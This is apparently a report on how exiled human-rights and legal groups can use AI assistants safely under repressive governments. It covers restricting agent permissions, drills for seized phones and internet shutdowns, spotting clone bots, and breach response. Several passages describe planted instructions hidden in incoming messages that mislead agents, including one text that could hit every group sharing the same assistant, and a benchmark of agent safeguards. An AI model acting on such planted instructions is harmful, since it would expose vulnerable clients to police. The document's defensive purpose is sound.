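Hong Kong's small groups admitted people whom members had met, and they had several administrators, so that if one was arrested, the others could remove them. Both rules also apply to an AI agent. Any new permission should require approval from two people who know each other in person. Several people in different places should be able to revoke the agent's keys immediately, without asking whoever set it up. The agent should never admit a user, add a recipient or widen anyone's access, including its own.

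An agent can also join a conversation without anyone vouching for it. According to Access Now, one person in a WhatsApp chat can ask Meta's assistant to summarise the messages without the others' consent, and the summaries pass through Meta's servers. Members can prevent this with a privacy setting, but they must turn it on separately for each chat.

An agent can't decide whom to admit, though. It can check that a form is complete or that a document looks valid, but some of the Hong Kong drivers who passed a licence check were undercover officers. Vouching means one person has seen how another behaves under pressure and will answer for them to friends. A model hasn't had that experience and has nothing to lose if it is wrong.

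An AI agent also can't earn trust the way a newcomer did over several weeks at the front. Six months of sorting messages correctly shows how the agent handles ordinary messages, but gives little information about how it would respond to a planted instruction, and a software update can change that response overnight. The group should therefore not widen the agent's permissions because it has performed well.

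Police can't pressure an AI agent with arrest, beatings or threats to family, as they can a human administrator, but they can arrest the person who holds its keys and use the keys themselves. They can also copy the keys and leave the agent running. When a protester disappeared, friends noticed within hours, but an agent goes on answering as usual after its keys are copied or someone misleads it. Staff have to look for signs in its log, such as the agent opening more files in a day than there were clients.

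The other difference is scale. An infiltrator had to spend weeks on each small group, but Nassi and colleagues point out that an attacker can target more people with almost no extra effort. If 50 groups use the same assistant with the same settings, a text that misleads one group's assistant will probably mislead the others the same afternoon. Groups that share a product should agree in advance to warn each other.

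### The objection that little benefit remains

Supporters of agents can fairly ask what a group gains from one this limited. The Human Rights Foundation promotes agents as a way to take whole jobs off a tiny staff, but an assistant that sees one file at a time and sends nothing by itself seems to offer little more than a form and some help with drafting.

The time saved depends on how long approval takes. If a lawyer needs 20 minutes to handle a request from scratch, 600 requests take 200 hours a month. If reading the request and correcting a draft takes five minutes, the narrow assistant saves 150 of those hours. The broad one might save nearly all 200, so the limits give up about a quarter of the benefit. If the drafts were so poor that lawyers had to rewrite most of them, most of the saving would disappear, but those drafts shouldn't be sent unread either.

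Software that restricts agents by design also seems to reduce their performance less than critics fear. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports on a preprint by James Peters-Gill and colleagues about a safeguard for agents that pass work to each other. No attack succeeded on one benchmark. On another, the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than they did with safeguards on each agent separately. The benchmarks don't measure the time people spend on approvals, and two tests can't show that no attack would ever work.

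The limits rule out some valuable work, such as noticing that the same investigator appears in 40 cases. The group can still do this by copying the files to an offline computer and running a model there. The files include text from strangers, which may contain planted instructions. These couldn't make the offline computer send anything out, but they could distort the result, so a lawyer should check the 40 cases before relying on the pattern. Agents can have much freer access to material that is already public, such as the group's website.

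Requiring human approval for each reply works worst at night. Someone the police have summoned for 9 a.m. may write at 2 a.m., when every lawyer is asleep. The group can write a small set of answers for such cases in advance and let the assistant choose one to send without approval. A planted instruction could then, at most, make the assistant send the wrong prepared answer to the person who wrote in.

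## Testing the tool and preparing for a breach

The lawyers in Vilnius would still have to find out whether their limits work before a client depends on them. These checks take a few weeks of staff time in all, and failing an early one can make the later ones pointless:

1. Ask who built the tool, where it stores data, for how long and who can read it. Access Now's Digital Security Helpline, a free emergency service for activists, asks such questions before adopting any tool. If it can't get answers, it prefers a less advanced tool that protects information.
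2. Send in an invented question containing a phrase that appears nowhere else. When the retention period ends, search for the phrase in the dashboard, the logs, the backups and the phone that sent it.
3. Put 300 realistic questions to the tool and have someone who knows local conditions read every answer.
4. Ask outsiders to trick it with planted instructions.
5. Have native speakers read the warning that users will see first.
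6. Run the four drills below.
7. Open the tool for a month to a few dozen people whom members know.

The number 300 comes from a calculation. If 1 per cent of answers were dangerous, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. A test with no dangerous answers is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, but only for questions like those in the test. Questions about a police summons need a separate test of 300. They should leave out important facts, as frightened people do and as HearsayBench's questions do.

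### Warning users before they type

Child Rights Connect sends children to a guide called "Before you talk to Advisy" and, before the conversation begins, reminds them not to share personal details. But the chatbot shows its welcome message in the browser's language only if that is an official UN language, so a child whose phone uses Persian or Belarusian gets it in English.

Police in Belarus have detained people just for pressing a Telegram bot's start button, so a warning inside the bot comes too late. It should appear on the page or post that links to the bot. For the Vilnius lawyers it might read: "Police can prosecute you for contacting us. Do not give names or addresses. We delete messages after seven days, but a seized phone may still show them." The warning should give the longest time that any company involved keeps messages, and the group has to update it whenever that time changes.

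### The four drills

Staff should run each drill with invented data, at a time most of them don't expect, and repeat it after any change of staff, provider or model. The suggested pass marks assume a tool that receives 100 messages a day and deletes them after seven days.

| Drill | Pass mark | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seizes a staff phone | Colleagues raise the alarm within three hours and cut off the phone within 15 minutes more. Whoever holds it has opened at most 65 messages | Only one person can revoke access, and that person is asleep. An old link or a second login still works. Nobody can tell which messages the "officer" opened |
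| The internet goes down | After three days without internet, texts or calls, all five testers can answer ten set questions from what they have | The offline guide is mostly links. The app saves an unsent question and sends it when the connection returns |
| A fake copy appears | At least 18 of 20 testers refuse to use it, and a warning reaches all 20 within a day | Testers judge by the logo. The group posts its warning only inside the real tool |
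| The provider withdraws service | Within an hour the usual address shows checked guidance and a notice | Users notice before staff do. Staff can't delete stored messages because the provider has locked their account |

#### A seized phone

Hong Kong's small groups assumed an arrest after two or three hours without an answer. An officer could copy a text archive in far less time. A bot collecting 100 messages a day would hold 109,500 after three years. At 500 bytes each, they come to about 55 megabytes, which would take about 45 seconds to copy over a connection of 10 megabits a second. Deleting messages after seven days would leave only 700, but an officer could copy those almost at once. Revoking access after three and a quarter hours would protect only messages that arrive later, and the 14 or so that arrive in the meantime would also be exposed.

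The server therefore has to limit how fast anyone can read messages. If each staff account can open 20 messages an hour and can't export them, an officer could read 65 in three and a quarter hours, while a member of staff could still read a day's messages in five. If someone inside the country has access for only an hour at a time, and colleagues speak to them before renewing it, their account would expose at most 20 people. The server must enforce the limit because an officer holding the phone can get round any limit in the app.

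The drill also has to test whether staff can use the log to list the 65 messages, so that they know how many people are at risk and which details police now have.

#### An internet cut

In January 2026 Iran also cut its domestic network, texts and landlines, according to Filterwatch, so a lawyer's phone number would have been useless for several days. The offline guide needs an address, a person to find, or advice that a reader can follow alone.

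An internet shutdown also removes the warning that a phone has been seized, because everyone inside the country stops answering at once and colleagues abroad can't tell an arrest from a lost connection. The safest rule is to suspend every account in the country as soon as the shutdown starts and to restore each one only after someone has recognised its owner's voice or met them.

#### A provider that withdraws

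Kokhanchuk reported for the news site NikVesti that Telegram blocked several official Ukrainian bots in April 2024, including the military intelligence service's. The intelligence service said users' personal data was safe. If Telegram can block a wartime government's bots, it can also block one run by a group of exiled lawyers.

Advisy's staff delete conversations by hand in the provider's dashboard. If the provider suspended their account, the conversations might stay on its servers with nobody at Child Rights Connect able to remove them. Automatic deletion and a contract requiring it to continue after suspension would deal with this.

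A provider can also change the model while the tool keeps running. Child Rights Connect plans to retest crisis answers, warnings and key languages after every update it learns of. Rerunning the 300 questions each month would catch updates the provider doesn't announce.

### Telling the real tool from a copy

A fake chatbot can copy the real one's logo, tone and welcome message, so only its address has to differ. The SSU, Ukraine's security service, runs a chatbot for reporting Russian recruiters, and Russia has made clones of it. The SSU tells people to enter only from its official pages and to treat extra letters, symbols or underscores in the name as signs of a fake. The advice about extra characters would have failed in Belarus, where the Belarusian Investigative Center's real bot had an underscore before "bot" in its name and the clone had none. Users have to compare the whole name with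 one they already trust.

A promise never to do something is easy to remember. BYSOL, the foundation that helps people flee Belarus, says it never handles requests by bot, so any evacuation bot in its name is a fake. But *Behind the Scenes* (Yahorau, 2026) reported that BYSOL had built a bot to collect information about people in need and prepare their fundraisers. Yahorau calls it an internal tool, and the promise still holds if only staff use it. If applicants ever write to it themselves, people can no longer rely on the rule to identify fakes.

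Fakes can appear within days of a breach. A reader commenting on Nasha Niva's *"Bysol" warns about a fake bot impersonating an evacuation service* (2026) said that the bot's ID number dated it to early 2025 and that a warning about it had circulated on 10 February that year, five days after the Hajun leak. Nobody has verified this, though it would make sense for police to set the trap while Hajun's sources were most afraid.

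Frightened people mostly follow someone they know. In *Digital Security for Dangerous Times*, Al-Maskati, the director of Access Now's helpline, told Kriesel about a shutdown during protests in a country he would not name. People there shared the helpline's contact details with a draft message to send, and the helpline received 50,000 requests. It could not support everyone who wrote, partly because it has to vet strangers.

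Filterwatch found something similar in Iran, where one person said, "My family and I were able to install [the tool] for many people". Users there also said they could not tell safe tools from malicious ones. Filterwatch recommends verified lists, though these don't help people who can't load the page, and bringing such helpers into the design and testing of tools.

This evidence is about installing tools, not spotting fakes, and a trusted relative can pass on a fake as easily as the real tool. A group should therefore teach a few helpers the exact address in person, have each helper teach relatives, and use the same people as testers in the fake-copy drill.

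Relatives are usually the first to hear of an arrest. Filterwatch wants its proposed help desk to use contacts at companies such as Meta, Google and Telegram to disable accounts upon arrest. Access Now's helpline already secures accounts for people who have been arrested, but it must check that the caller isn't trying to get into someone else's account. Each member of staff should name two relatives or friends in advance, and the group should introduce itself to a help desk before launch, when there is time for vetting.

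### The first days after a breach

Anton Matolka warned Hajun's sources on 5 February 2025, the day of the breach. His warning was honest, but individual sources could not tell from it whether police had their messages.

After the Hajun data breach, fifty people asked BYSOL for advice or help within 24 hours, according to Euroradio. According to Pozirk's *BySol reports soaring evacuation requests after opposition chat data breach*, after four days the foundation had received 150 requests from people seeking to leave, and border guards had stepped up checks, apparently to find Hajun's sources. Anyone who waited for a first arrest before deciding whether to leave would have faced those stricter checks.

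Reform.news' *BYSOL Raises More Than €1.25 Million in Aid Over the Year* reports that BYSOL recorded 140 evacuation cases in all of 2025, fewer than the requests from those four days. Some people who asked may have left on their own or stayed, and BYSOL may have been unable to help others. If each request took an hour, each member of a team of four, the size of BYSOL's team in 2026, would have worked more than nine hours a day on requests alone. A group with its own bot should agree in advance who will take these calls, and warn those people when it warns the public.

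In spring 2026 the Belarusian Investigative Center responded to an alleged breach that may never have happened. State media claimed that a hack had forced the centre to replace its bot with direct messages. On 30 March the centre denied any leak but advised people to delete their chats with the bot, especially if they were in Belarus or planning to go there, according to the Belarusian Association of Journalists' *State propaganda claims BIC website and chatbot hacked*. On 2 April state television threatened to prosecute everyone who had written to the bot.

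The centre then carried out another internal review and told people who had written to the clone to ask BYSOL what to do next. It bases its denial on its own checks, while the accusation relies on screenshots from a broadcaster that has strong reason to frighten sources.

The centre's advice to delete the dialogue was sensible either way, because it would be visible on a seized phone. Its reassurance that users of the real bot faced no additional risk covered only the risk from the hack. The Belarusian Association of Journalists says the Supreme Court ruled the centre an extremist formation in September 2023, so writing to the real bot had already been legally dangerous for more than two years.

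### Deciding to close

Pausing a tool and closing it are separate decisions. Any staff member should be able to stop the tool from taking messages within minutes, without asking permission. Two people should have to approve reopening it, and only once they know how the intruder got in, what the intruder could read, and that every old link and login has been disabled. If they can't establish this within a few days, the tool should be closed. Repeatedly failing the seized-phone drill is also a reason to close it, even if there has been no breach.

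A police-linked channel offered Hajun's sources lighter punishment if the project closed, and Hajun closed the same day without giving a reason. Closing was right because the project could no longer protect anyone who wrote to it. But it did little for the existing sources, since courts were still trying people in the case at the end of November 2026, according to Charter 97.

A group that closes its tool should leave a notice at the old address saying when the tool stopped, which contacts are genuine and that nothing has replaced it. The group has to keep control of that address, or police can take it over and wait for people to come back. It also has to delete the data it still holds, after asking a lawyer whether any court order forbids this.

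### Who pays for support

Support for people exposed by a leak lasts far longer than the technical repair. BYSOL's payments to released prisoners give a rough idea of the cost. In the summer of 2026 it paid 67,000 euros to 67 prisoners and their families, about 1,000 euros each, and two earlier campaigns raised a little over 2,000 euros per person, according to BYSOL. If a tenth of the people in a stolen archive needed 2,000 euros each, the total would be 140,000 euros for an archive of 700 people and about 22 million euros for one of 109,500, which is about 17 times what BYSOL raised in 2025. Evacuating a family may cost more than the 2,000 euros assumed here.

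Donors give more readily for emergencies than for ongoing work. BYSOL's four campaigns for released prisoners raised more than half a million euros in a year. Its GlobalGiving page, which collects regular support for the hotline, evacuations and casework, had raised $303 of its $50,000 goal by October. Liapeika (2025) describes the same pattern among exiled Belarusian groups, which depend on international grants because donations rarely cover running costs.

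Those grants have shrunk since the United States cut nearly all its foreign aid in early 2025. Al-Maskati says that at least six digital security help desks disappeared and that organisations often laid off their IT and security staff first. His team of 25 takes no American money, but it has frozen hiring because its funders are stretching their budgets to fill the gap. Access Now's *How U.S. funding cuts expose civil society to digital attacks* adds that Britain, the Netherlands and France announced aid cuts too. Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of Trump* reports drastic cuts to safety training for activists.

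The count of six comes from one director, and much of the other evidence comes from groups that are asking for money. Human Rights Watch's *US Foreign Aid Cuts Harm Human Rights Globally* (2026) covers digital security in its survey of harm in 16 countries, but Iran, Russia, Belarus and Hong Kong are not among them. The trend is still clear, and a group launching a tool now can't assume that another group's help desk will have the capacity to help.

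A breach can also drive away the funder. In the summer of 2024 Belarusian police got a database of aid recipients from a volunteer for BY_Help, another relief initiative, and detained or prosecuted more than 50 people. The International Humanitarian Fund later ended its support, partly because of weak security and poor records, according to Charter 97's *A Spokeswoman For The International Humanitarian Fund Explained Why The Organization Parted* (2025). The fund had good grounds, but people harmed by a leak need money most just when a funder may withdraw. Before launch, a group should ask its funder to set aside money for them that a separate organisation can pay out. That organisation should keep as little data about them as the tool does.
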